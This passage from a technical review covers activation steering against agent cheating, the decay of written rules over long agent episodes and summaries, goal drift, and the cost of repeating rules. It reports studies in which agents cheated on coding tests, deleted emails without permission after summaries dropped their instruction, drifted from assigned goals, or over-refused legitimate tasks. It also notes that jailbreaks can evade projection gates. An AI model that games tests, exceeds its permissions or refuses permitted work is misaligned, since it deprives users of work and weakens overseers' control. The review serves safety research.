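| Constant push of −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Constant push of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Capping clearly reduced cheating with no visible loss of capability, but a constant push at every reasoning token did about as well. Capping disturbs the model's states less, which may matter over longer runs or on other tasks, but this advantage did not show up in the results. A low cap is also less selective, because more tokens exceed it and get pushed.

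With only 60 runs per setting, the test could easily miss a moderate alignment tax. The 90% confidence interval for the unsteered agent's solve rate runs from 65% to 83%. The best result in the study came from a vector trained to make honest statements more likely. With a constant push of 16, the agent never cheated and solved 82% of the tasks, but that rate is within the unsteered agent's interval, so it is not good evidence that steering improved the agent's coding. A similar vector trained for capping also eliminated cheating at its strictest setting, but the agent then solved only 65% of the original tasks.

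The written rules worked as well as most of the steering, but adding one sentence that told the agent to disregard them undid most of their benefit. Meek and colleagues did not report how the steered agents responded to that sentence, so the comparison shows a weakness in the prompt but not that steering avoids it.

They also tried the method on 309 requests in ordinary language, using vectors trained specifically to make the model refuse to cheat. Without steering, the model cheated on 42% of the requests and gave broken answers to 4%. One cap reduced cheating to 18%, with 8% broken answers, while one constant push reduced it to 12%, with 6% broken, so capping again had no clear advantage. A stronger push cut cheating to 6% but raised broken answers to 11%, an alignment tax that had not appeared in the coding tests.

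### The cost of checking and the ways a gate can miss

Checking a projection takes very little computation. Eshraghi and colleagues estimate the extra work at about a millionth of what the model already does for each token. Herbster and colleagues measured 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering, 60.6 with uniform steering, and 60.8 and 61.3 with the selective methods. The differences are within measurement noise. They timed one reply at a time, so a service that handles many users at once would need its own measurement.

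Most of the work comes before deployment. The developer needs access to the model's internal state, labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, and tests to choose the layer, strength and threshold. Collecting examples of agent behaviour can be slow. Each of Meek and colleagues' runs took about three hours on a high-end graphics processor.

A badly placed threshold can make a gate worse than no gate. On Llama 3.3 70B, the states for neutral text, including MMLU questions, lay near or below the honesty boundary. The target method therefore treated ordinary questions as dishonest and pushed their states a long way, which explains its loss of about 16 points on MMLU. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same method lost less than one point. The mirror method was safer on Llama because the size of its push depends on the distance from the boundary, and a cap has the same advantage.

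A threshold that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. Meek and colleagues could reuse some of their steering directions when moving from code to ordinary language, but they needed 91 examples to set new thresholds and strengths. Developers will probably need to repeat this step for each new language or type of task, and after any further training.

Harm that the gate does not detect is more worrying. A projection gate depends on harmful text looking harmful in the model's internal state, and Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks can make a harmful request look much like a harmless one. The gate would then leave steering off when it is most needed. An uncertainty gate may rarely fire once a harmful answer is well under way, because the model may by then predict each next word with high confidence.

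Even a correct detection may come too late, because the gate responds to the state at the current token, and steering that state does not remove harmful words already in the reply. This matters most at the opening, so for safety it makes sense to steer the first few tokens of replies to risky requests regardless of the test, and to use the gate for the rest. Nobody has yet compared this combination with either method alone.

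The share of steered tokens is the easiest warning sign to monitor. The developer can record it separately for harmless requests, plainly harmful ones and known jailbreaks. If the share is high on harmless requests, the gate is adding to the alignment tax and its threshold needs to change. If it is close to zero on jailbreaks that succeed, stronger steering won't help, because the gate rarely applies it. The developer then needs a different direction or a separate classifier that reads the text.

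## Agents: how long rules stated at the start keep working

Most developers steer their agents with written rules in the system prompt, a project file or the first message. Some of these rules hold for a whole episode, while others fail within ten turns. The difference depends on whether the rule is still in the context, what else the context contains and whether the model's training supports the rule, and only a little on the number of turns.

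### What weakens a rule

An agent's context fills up with file contents, logs and command results. When it is nearly full, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. A rule stated at the start of the episode can therefore stop working for several reasons, and each needs its own test.

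| Cause | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The rule is still in context, but the model attends to it less as other text accumulates | Replace the other text with neutral text of the same length |
| Deletion | A summary leaves the rule out | Look for the rule in the summary |
| Competition | The rule is still in context, but other text argues against it or shows the agent breaking it | Swap the history for one of the same length without those arguments or violations |

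An agent may recite a rule correctly and break it in the next turn, so asking it to recite its rules is a poor substitute for these tests. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) separates remembering a rule from still acting on it, and tests whether models keep following the rule under ordinary social pressure.

### Eight rules over 25 turns

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) studied rules that stay in the context throughout, using 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers. In each trial, the model helped debug a web application and, at turn 2, read a policy file containing eight rules. Three rules required every reply to start with the word "STATUS", include an incident number and end with an audit tag. The other five banned bullet points, code blocks, headers, the first person and the word "however".

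The conversation continued with routine requests until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asked for a detailed report on the incident. A program then checked the report against all eight rules. Most combinations of model, depth and condition had 30 trials.

The experiment had three arms. In the basic arm, the model had three simple tools. In the second, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens. The third replaced these with descriptions of 20 monitoring tools that had a similar structure but were unrelated to cloud operations. This was meant to separate the effect of length from that of content, but Gamage ran it only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

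The clearest decay came from Mistral Large 3. The table shows the share of its reports that followed each rule in the basic arm.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
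| "STATUS" at the start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Audit tag at the end | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |

An operator who checked only for the required items would have seen almost nothing wrong. The decay did not affect every ban, though, and compliance with the other three never fell below 87%.

The contrast between banning and requiring is less clear on other models. Gamage recorded results for each rule on only four of the twelve models. On Qwen 3.5, compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60% to 10% in the basic arm, but at every depth more than half of the reports also lacked the required audit tag. Nemotron 120B followed the ban in 77% of reports at turn 5 and in 43–63% later, with no steady decline, and it did worst on all three required items at turn 5. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of its 363 trials, and nobody knows why.

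For the other eight models, the data show only whether a report broke any rule at all. In the basic arm, the share of reports that broke at least one rule rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 on Llama 3.3 70B, and from 16% to 27% on Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 showed no steady trend. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial at every depth, so decay can't explain its failures.

Gamage's explanation for the contrast is that a ban has to overcome the model's habits in every reply, while the text of the ban gets further away. A required item also appears in each reply, which gives the model a recent example to copy. A ban leaves no such example, and once the model has used a bullet point, it has an example of breaking the rule. The study can't separate the effect of this copying from that of dilution. If copying explains much of the result, required items persist because of the text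 the model has already written, as a refusal does.

### Tokens, turns and content

In a regression over about 4,000 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, but the number of turns did not. Developers should therefore track how many tokens back a rule is, not how many turns, since one turn may add a short message and the next a huge log file. The contexts never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, so a rule can fail long before the context window is full.

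Neutral tool descriptions were somewhat longer than the cloud ones but produced only 38% of the effect on Gemini and none of it on Llama, so content mattered more than length on both models. The regression may have attributed some of the effect of content to length, because the trials with cloud tools also had far more tokens (12,623 on average at turn 5, compared with 2,639 without them). The cause of Mistral's decay remains unclear, because neither Gemini nor Llama showed clear decay on individual rules.

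Extra tool descriptions can also reduce compliance with a rule from the start. At turn 5, they lowered compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% on Mistral and from 60% to 10% on Qwen. By turn 25, Mistral followed the ban in 20% of reports with or without the extra descriptions. If a developer tests rules on an agent with three tools and deploys it with thirty, compliance may never reach the level measured in the test.

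### Gamage's intervals for repeating the rules

Gamage recommends repeating the rules at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 turns for Mistral Large 3. The abstract includes the claim that repetition restores compliance, but Gamage did not repeat the rules in any trial. Gamage inferred the recommendations from the decay curves, where compliance with the bullet-point ban falls to 50% at 7.1 turns for Qwen (95% interval 5.0 to 10.5) and 10.6 turns for Mistral (5.0 to 16.7).

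These numbers are too generous to use as safety margins, because a safety rule that fails half the time has already failed. The Qwen figure also fits only the basic arm. The paper says it comes from the arm with cloud tools, but compliance there never exceeded 13%. Finally, the calculation assumes that repeating a rule makes it work as well as it did at the start, even though the context by then contains the model's own violations.

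The study has other limits as a guide to safety. All eight rules concern formatting, so a ban on revealing passwords may decay at a different rate or not at all. The model received the rules in a file, not in the system prompt, which models may treat as more authoritative. Gamage asked a factual question after each report but did not score the answers, so the results do not show whether the models were also getting worse at the task.

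### When a summary leaves the rule out

Gamage's trials involved no summarising, but in longer episodes compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, can remove a rule that agents had been following. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. Across seven models and nine tasks, no agent broke a rule while the full context was available. After one summary, agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% for agents that had never received it. By the measure used in a switch-off test, only about a third of the rule's effect survived.

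The rate of rule-breaking was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. GLM's advantage came from the summaries it wrote. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries in a separate test, it broke the rules in 53% of episodes. Developers therefore need to test the model that writes the summaries as well as the one that acts on them.

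Chen also separated the effect of deleting the rule from the effect of diluting it in a long context. GLM never broke the rule in an uncut context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The test shows that omitting the rule is enough to cause the failure, but 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out dilution over a long episode.

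The effect of summarising depended heavily on where the rule was. Summarising did not increase violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and by 33 when it came from a tool, as Gamage's rules did. A method that kept the oldest turn word for word also prevented violations. A protected place in the context is the best choice for a developer who wants to state the rules only once.

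Restating a lost rule does not always make an agent follow it again. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent reviewed an email inbox and had instructions not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was summarised at 100,000 tokens. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Restating the instruction lowered the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the user's request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails, so a restated instruction would conflict with a false description of what the user wanted.

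In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, mostly on open-weight models, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Some methods kept about 90% on tool-use transcripts of 10,000 tokens, but retention fell as the transcripts grew. Marking a rule as important helped somewhat, but most rules were still lost even when the wording was emphatic.

Stronger models also lose rules when they summarise. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access, and no reuse of the original program inside the new one. The summarising prompt asked for constraints to be kept, but summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The average number omitted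 rose from 0.9 in the first summary to 1.9 in the tenth. Each summary builds on the last, so an omitted rule rarely returns.

Task scores would not have revealed the missing rules. Summarising earlier and more often made no measurable difference to performance on the two models with the largest context windows, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The missing rules do not explain the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first summary. Losing a rule makes a violation more likely, but an agent may still follow a rule it has lost or break one it can read.

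### Which instructions summaries keep

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A language model judged which instructions survived and put the overall loss at 19%. A second judge put it at 24.5%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

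This finding suggests a different dividing line from Gamage's. "Run the tests before every commit" requires an action, but it is an instruction about how to work, which summaries often omit. Instructions about the product are less likely to be lost because the agent needs them to continue the task and can often recover them from the files it has already written. Most safety rules are about how the agent should behave, so they leave no such trace in the files, whether they ban an action or require one.

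Rewording a ban as a requirement may therefore help when the rule is diluted, but not when it is deleted. A developer could replace "never delete files without permission" with an instruction to list the files and record the user's approval before each deletion. Each recorded approval would then be an example for later turns. The idea follows from Gamage's explanation, but none of these studies tested it, and an agent could keep recording approvals after it had stopped waiting for them.

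### Goal drift

Goal drift means that an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested for goal drift in simulated stock trading over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Each agent had a goal, such as maximising profit, while messages and news pushed it towards a competing one, such as reducing emissions. All the agents drifted to some degree, and they became more likely to copy patterns in their own history as the context grew.

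Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with ten runs per condition. Their drift score is 0 when all the money is in stocks that suit the goal and 1 when it is all in stocks that oppose it. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B stayed close to 0.

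The results changed when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Their system prompt stated the correct goal, but the history showed an agent ignoring it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reasoned before acting usually recognised the right goal, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a harder version, where the goal had changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten steps. Several others invested new money correctly but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they already held.

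Menon and colleagues also rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, leaving the agent's history unchanged. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one. Early behaviour can therefore outlast the instruction that produced it, which helps when that behaviour was good but makes a late correction less reliable.

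The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to order a queue of patients, most models recovered from a history that had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B was the main exception. Clear wording also helped. In the trading test, GPT-5-mini kept fully to its goal only when the prompt explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held.

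### Rules that conflict with trained values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of value-based rules in a system prompt. Coding agents completed 12 tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code contained comments in favour of the opposite value. Each condition had ten runs on each of three models.

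GPT-5 mini drifted furthest when the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security. At first it followed the rule, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to the speed rule but drifted from other rules when comments appealed to privacy or security. In one test, by contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned a privacy rule under pressure to keep the data more useful.

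In the clearest comparison, time alone had little effect on compliance. Told to leave user data unmasked, GPT-5 mini almost never broke the rule over the 12 tasks without opposing comments, but broke it nearly every time when the comments were present. The comments accumulated as the work went on, so violations in those runs rose partly because there were more arguments against the rule, not only because the rule was older.

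Chen's results fit this pattern. Summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or an English-only policy. The increase was only 6 points for general safety norms that models already tend to follow, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A developer who tests only obvious safety norms may conclude that the written rules have lasted, when the model is complying mostly because of its training.

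### Drift without opposing arguments

Agents can also change during ordinary work. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real sessions, most of them in software engineering and some lasting thousands of steps. They copied the context at various points and added an unrelated question to the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. They scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer matched the model's usual assistant manner. In a detailed test of one session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session's text than after meaningless text of the same length.

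The change was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Summarising did not reliably remove it or make it worse. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real working material in general, not length or one particular history. These are changes in manner, and most don't affect safety. On some Anthropic models, however, they coincided with longer replies and more failures to follow a simple format instruction. That instruction came at the end of the context, so neither forgetting nor distance from the current turn can explain the failures.

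*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of repeating instructions, which Gamage's study does not. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full description of the student reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. A correction written for the specific behaviour that had faded reduced it by 87%. Nothing eliminated the drift, so the results don't support the idea that repeating a rule resets it completely. Safety rules may respond better, because each reminder in the study stayed in the context for only one reply and playing a distractible student goes against a model's usual manner.

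### How far a constitution stated at the start lasts

These experiments tested single rules, short lists, goals and personas, but none tested a full written constitution over a long episode. A developer can therefore predict how long a constitution will keep working only from the kinds of principle it contains.

Principles that match the model's training are the most likely to last. Privacy and security rules mostly held through 12 coding tasks, and general safety norms mostly held after a summary. Training a model on a constitution can make it follow those principles more reliably. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable principles and checks them in adversarial conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 violated 15% of them and Sonnet 4.6 violated 2%. This result doesn't show how long rules stated in a prompt last.

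Rules specific to the developer's organisation can hold just as well while the model can still read them, as they did in all of Chen's uncut contexts, but they depend far more on surviving compaction. Bans that go against a model's habits, such as Gamage's ban on bullet points, are the least reliable. Some models break them within ten turns even when nothing has been deleted.

Among the models tested, Gemma 4 31B kept to formatting rules best, GPT-5.1 was least affected by a bad history, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost the fewest rules when summarising. No model was tested on all three, so these results do not rank the models, and a newer model needs its own test.

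For most agents, stating the constitution once is reasonable if it sits in a system message that compaction cannot alter and the episode stays within a length the developer has tested. Otherwise, the developer should restate the rules after every compaction, which adds little text compared with repeating them every few turns. The software that carries out the agent's actions should enforce rules that must never fail, such as a ban on deleting a production database, so that they don't depend on the model's attention.

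A sudden rise in violations after a summary suggests that the summary left out the rule. A gradual rise suggests dilution or competition, which the developer can tell apart by rerunning the late turns with a clean history of the same length. If the violations disappear, the cause is probably competition, and repeating the rule may not be enough. It is safer to start a fresh context with the rules and a checked account of the work.

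## Agents: what repeating the rules costs

Repeating the rules can win back much of the influence they lose over a long episode, but every repeat adds text for the model to process. It can also distract the agent, make it too cautious or lead it to stop early. Developers have four main ways to bring rules back:

- Repeat the full set at fixed intervals. This needs no judgement about which rule matters, but it adds the most text.
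- Insert a short reminder just before a decision where the agent is likely to go wrong. The software has to recognise that moment.
- Store the rules outside the context and retrieve the ones that apply to the current task. The search may find the wrong rule or none.
- Carry the rules in a summary that the software updates as the work goes on. Any update may drop one.

### An 800-token set of rules over 100 turns

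An agent's model normally processes its whole context again at every turn, so the developer pays for the same text many times. If the rules take up 800 tokens and the run lasts 100 turns, stating them once at the start uses 800 × 100 = 80,000 input tokens over the run.

Now suppose the software repeats them every 7 turns, the interval that Gamage proposed for Qwen 3.5, and leaves every copy in the context. It adds 14 copies, at turns 7, 14 and so on up to 98. The model reads the copy from turn 7 in 94 turns and the copy from turn 98 in only 3. All 14 copies together make 679 readings, or 543,200 more tokens. The rules now account for 623,200 tokens, nearly eight times as many as before. A good approximation is

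extra tokens ≈ rule length × (number of turns)² ÷ (2 × interval)

Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the extra tokens, while doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples them, to 2.2 million.

How much the repeats add, relative to the total, depends on how much other text each turn adds. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens of other text, the model processes about 5 million tokens over the run without the repeats, and the repeats add about 11%. If every turn adds only 100 tokens, the repeats nearly double the total.

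### Caching, and the trouble with deleting old copies

Prompt caching cuts the price of rereading input to roughly a tenth of normal. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider can reuse its stored results when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. Any change to the text breaks the match, and the model has to process everything from that point on again at full price.

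Deleting old copies of the rules to save tokens is therefore risky. The table compares five designs for the 100-turn run. Its figures are based on cached tokens costing a tenth of the full price and each turn adding 1,000 tokens of other text. They exclude any charge for writing to the cache.

| What the software adds | Extra tokens, no caching | Extra cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
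| All the rules every 7 turns, every copy kept | 543,200 | 64,400 |
| All the rules every 7 turns, previous copy deleted | 75,200 | 87,800 |
| All the rules every 7 turns, each copy removed after one turn | 11,200 | 11,200 |
| All the rules every turn, each copy removed after one turn | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| A 50-token reminder every 7 turns, every copy kept | 33,950 | 4,025 |

Deleting the previous copy of the rules costs more than keeping it. After each deletion, the model has to reprocess the cached conversation that followed the copy, which is about six turns, or 6,000 tokens. Over 13 deletions, losing the cache discount costs the equivalent of 70,200 full-price tokens, while carrying fewer copies saves only 46,800. Deletion saves money only if the turns are shorter than about 670 tokens each.

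A temporary copy of the rules avoids the problem because it comes last in the input, so removing it leaves the cached text before it unchanged. Even adding a fresh copy at every turn costs only about a quarter more than keeping 14 old ones, and it ensures that the rules are always the most recent text. Permanent copies are cheapest to remove during compaction, which changes the history and breaks the cache anyway.

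In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested caching in more than 500 sessions of a web research agent with a 10,000-token system prompt. The best caching method for each of four models cut costs by 41–80% and the wait for the first token by 6–31%. Most of the saving came from caching the system prompt, so they recommend putting anything that changes, such as the time or the user's details, at the end of that prompt.

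Caching mistakes are easy to miss because the agent still works. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 caching faults in ten open-source agents, and 108 produced no error, only higher costs and delays. One agent kept rebuilding its cache because it deleted old images from its history after three turns. Deleting old rules would have the same effect. Another agent reassembled its system prompt at every turn, which raised costs by about 75%. Cached results also expire, sometimes after five minutes, so a rule that makes the agent wait for human approval can add the cost of reprocessing the whole context.

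Caching can reverse which design is cheaper. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) compared keeping the full history with a shorter, curated context that the software refreshed at intervals. On chains of 60 steps without caching, the full history cost $2.03 per run and the curated context $0.74. With caching, the full history cost $0.37 and the curated context $0.66, because each refresh wrote new text to the cache. But the agent succeeded in only 74% of runs with the full history and in all runs with the curated context. Refreshing every 20 steps instead of every 5 cut the cost from $0.66 to $0.55 without lowering the success rate, though these tasks may have been too easy to show a drop.

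### Reminders at the point of decision

A short reminder uses far fewer tokens than a full copy of the rules, and its timing may matter more than its length. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OPENDEV, an open-source coding agent, times short reminders. After each action and before the next call to the model, eight detectors check for known problems. These include declaring the work finished with items left on the to-do list, reading five files in a row without doing anything else, and retrying a tool that the user has refused.

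When a detector fires, the software adds a brief message about that problem, such as a list of the unfinished items. It presents the message as if it came from the user because, according to Bui, models complied more often with user messages than with system messages late in a session. Bui also found that models learn to ignore a reminder that appears at every turn, and that some agents got stuck responding to the reminder itself. OPENDEV therefore limits each type of reminder. It sends at most two about unfinished items and three about recovering from an error, and it sends several others only once.

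These claims come from experience building the system. Bui gives no compliance rates for user and system messages and doesn't compare task success or safety with and without reminders. For other parts of the design, Bui reports that staged compaction reduced the peak context used by tool results by about 54%, and that caching cut the input cost of the stable part of the system prompt by about 88%.

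Most of the detectors deal with incomplete or failed work, so the design would need different triggers for safety. A developer could add a reminder before the agent deletes a file, sends a message or spends money. The developer would also have to rethink the limits, because a cap of two reminders leaves the third deletion without one. OPENDEV relies on stronger measures than reminders for dangerous actions. It withholds editing tools while the agent plans, asks for approval and blocks some destructive commands.

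### What restating a rule gains

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, measured the value of restating a rule at the right moment. GHOST is their name for when an agent overlooks a safety rule from many turns earlier, although nobody has attacked the agent or withdrawn the rule. They built 103 scenarios involving files, email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. In one, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it.

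The long version of each scenario continues with 56 to 160 messages of harmless conversation, about 6,000 tokens, on subjects such as the literature of Kyoto. The user then asks the agent to resume the task, either restating the rule or leaving the agent to find it in the history. A program checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it broke the rule. Shen and colleagues ran every scenario five times on seven models.

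| Model | Finished but broke the rule: not restated → restated | Finished in total: not restated → restated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% → 1.0% | 88.7% → 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7% → 1.2% | 89.3% → 86.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.9% → 0.2% | 82.5% → 84.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 9.7% → 2.9% | 78.6% → 78.6% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 9.5% → 0.6% | 86.2% → 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.1% → 2.5% | 78.1% → 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% → 17.5% | 28.5% → 30.5% |

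Restating the rule prevented most violations on every model except Llama, which could rarely do the tasks. Only DeepSeek finished fewer tasks as a result, and the drop was small. Restating the rule made little difference in short conversations, so the intervening chat weakened the rule's effect in longer ones.

This is close to the best case for repetition, because the user supplied the right rule at the right time. A deployed system has to find the rule itself. Shen and colleagues compared several ways of finding it on Qwen3.5-4B, the smaller of the two Qwen models, in the long scenarios where the user did not restate the rule.

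| What the software added | Finished safely | Finished but broke the rule | Finished in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.0% | 31.1% | 78.1% |
| A general reminder to follow earlier requirements | 50.5% | 28.0% | 78.5% |
| Three earlier messages, retrieved by shared words | 57.5% | 16.5% | 74.0% |
| Memory notes and the last 12 messages | 58.4% | 23.7% | 82.1% |
| A summary written for the task | 56.9% | 35.3% | 92.2% |
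| The stored rule that matched the task | 76.3% | 4.3% | 80.6% |
| The stored rule and a check before each action | 81.2% | 1.9% | 83.1% |

The general reminder told the agent to recover its earlier requirements without listing them, and it helped so little that the difference may be due to chance. Retrieving earlier messages that shared words with the later request nearly halved the violations, but this method can miss a rule when the request is worded differently.

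The summary produced the highest completion rate but also the most violations, so a developer who looked only at completed tasks would choose the least safe method in the table. The summary probably kept the task clear while losing or weakening the rule.

The last two rows come from STAR-Guard, Shen and colleagues' own method. A separate model reads every user message and stores any lasting safety rule, along with the object and action it covers. When a later request matches a stored rule, the software adds the rule to it. In the full version, a program also checks each action before the agent takes it. If the agent tries to delete a file without a backup, the program makes the backup first. If the rule forbids the deletion altogether, the program blocks it. On GPT-5.5, the full version raised safe completion from 76.3% to 94.0%, with no violations.

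STAR-Guard needs an extra model call for each user message, but Shen and colleagues report no token counts, delays or numbers of steps, so its overhead is unclear. Their rules all required one action before another, and they limited the agent to five model calls per task. The results may differ for a general ban during a 100-turn coding job.

Even a small remaining failure rate adds up. If an agent has at least a probability p of breaking a rule at each of n opportunities, and has kept to it so far, then

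chance of at least one violation ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At GPT-5.5's rate of 1% with the rule restated, 100 similar tasks would give about a 63% chance of at least one violation.

### Task success with and without safety instructions

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that scores both an agent's progress and the harm it causes. Agents trained to earn points often behaved unethically. Moral instructions in the prompt reduced the harm but also tended to reduce the points. The games measure choices in fiction, so the results are weak evidence of how much safety instructions would reduce task success for an agent that edits code or manages accounts.

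More recent results suggest that a clear, relevant rule does not have to reduce task success. In Meek and colleagues' coding tests, written rules stopped almost all the cheating, and the agent solved about as many of the original tasks as before. The rules appeared once, in the prompt, so the tests did not measure the effect of repeating them.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow rules carried in a summary. Five models handled simulated operations jobs, such as restoring a faulty website, that always offered both an approved way to proceed and a forbidden action. The agents broke no rules in 100 runs when the shortened context included the rules, just as with the full history, but broke a rule in 87% of runs when it left them out. Like Chen's test, this shows that a faithful summary can keep agents within the rules, but not that a model will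 write one.

All 100 runs with the faithful summary also ended safely, meaning that the agent finished the job, reported that it could not proceed or asked a person for help. An agent that asked for help every time would have scored just as well, so the result does not measure how often agents finished the job. In a separate test on six other kinds of job, agents with the full rules in context still crossed a boundary in 9% of runs where they had the chance.

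General warnings help less reliably. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that explicit safety reminders reduced unsafe behaviour for most but not all models and types of risk. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), agents were less safe at the start of a session than later on. A safety instruction in the system prompt made them safer throughout, but they were still less safe at the start. Adding examples of refusals to the context also improved safety, but the agents then refused legitimate tasks and became less useful, and in some cases their safety dropped sharply. A developer who repeats rules should therefore be wary of adding examples of refusals to each copy.

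Giving an agent more information when it chooses an action can also change its behavior without making it safer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that one Qwen model followed safety requirements less often when it was only shown forecasts of an action's consequences. When the forecasts constrained the choice of action, another model's safety score rose by 5.8 percentage points, but its completion rate fell by 4.7 points.

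Blocking actions also has an alignment tax. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), checks on airline and retail agents stopped up to 94% of actions that broke the rules. But after a block, the agents found another way to finish in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. The checks also made conversations longer and used more computation. STAR-Guard may have done better partly because it could carry out the missing step itself instead of leaving the agent to work it out.

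### Distraction, caution and stopping early

Repeated rules take some of the model's attention away from the task. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025) analyses a related method that adds a fixed number, B, to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens. This multiplies their weight relative to the rest of the context by e^B. The paper's theory predicts that raising B makes the instruction harder to override, but that setting it too high suppresses details the model needs for its answer.

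Extra copies of the rules should have a similar effect. If the model paid equal attention to all 15 copies in the worked example, the rules would have 15 times the weight of a single copy, equivalent to a B of about 2.7. In Guardieiro and colleagues' test on a small model trained for logic puzzles, a B of 2.5 lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.3%. Those puzzles contain little of the detail an agent has to track, so the loss could be larger in real work. The agent would get file names wrong, forget requests or discuss the rules instead of the task.

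Excessive caution is easier to measure. Shen and colleagues also tested TrustAgent, an existing method in which a model checks each plan against the safety rules and asks for corrections. They gave it the correct rule for every task. Violations on Qwen3.5-4B fell from 31.1% to 5.2%, but the agent finished only 59% of tasks, compared with 78% without a defence. Restating the same rule in the user's request led to fewer violations and a completion rate of 85%, so the agent could follow the rule without finishing fewer tasks.

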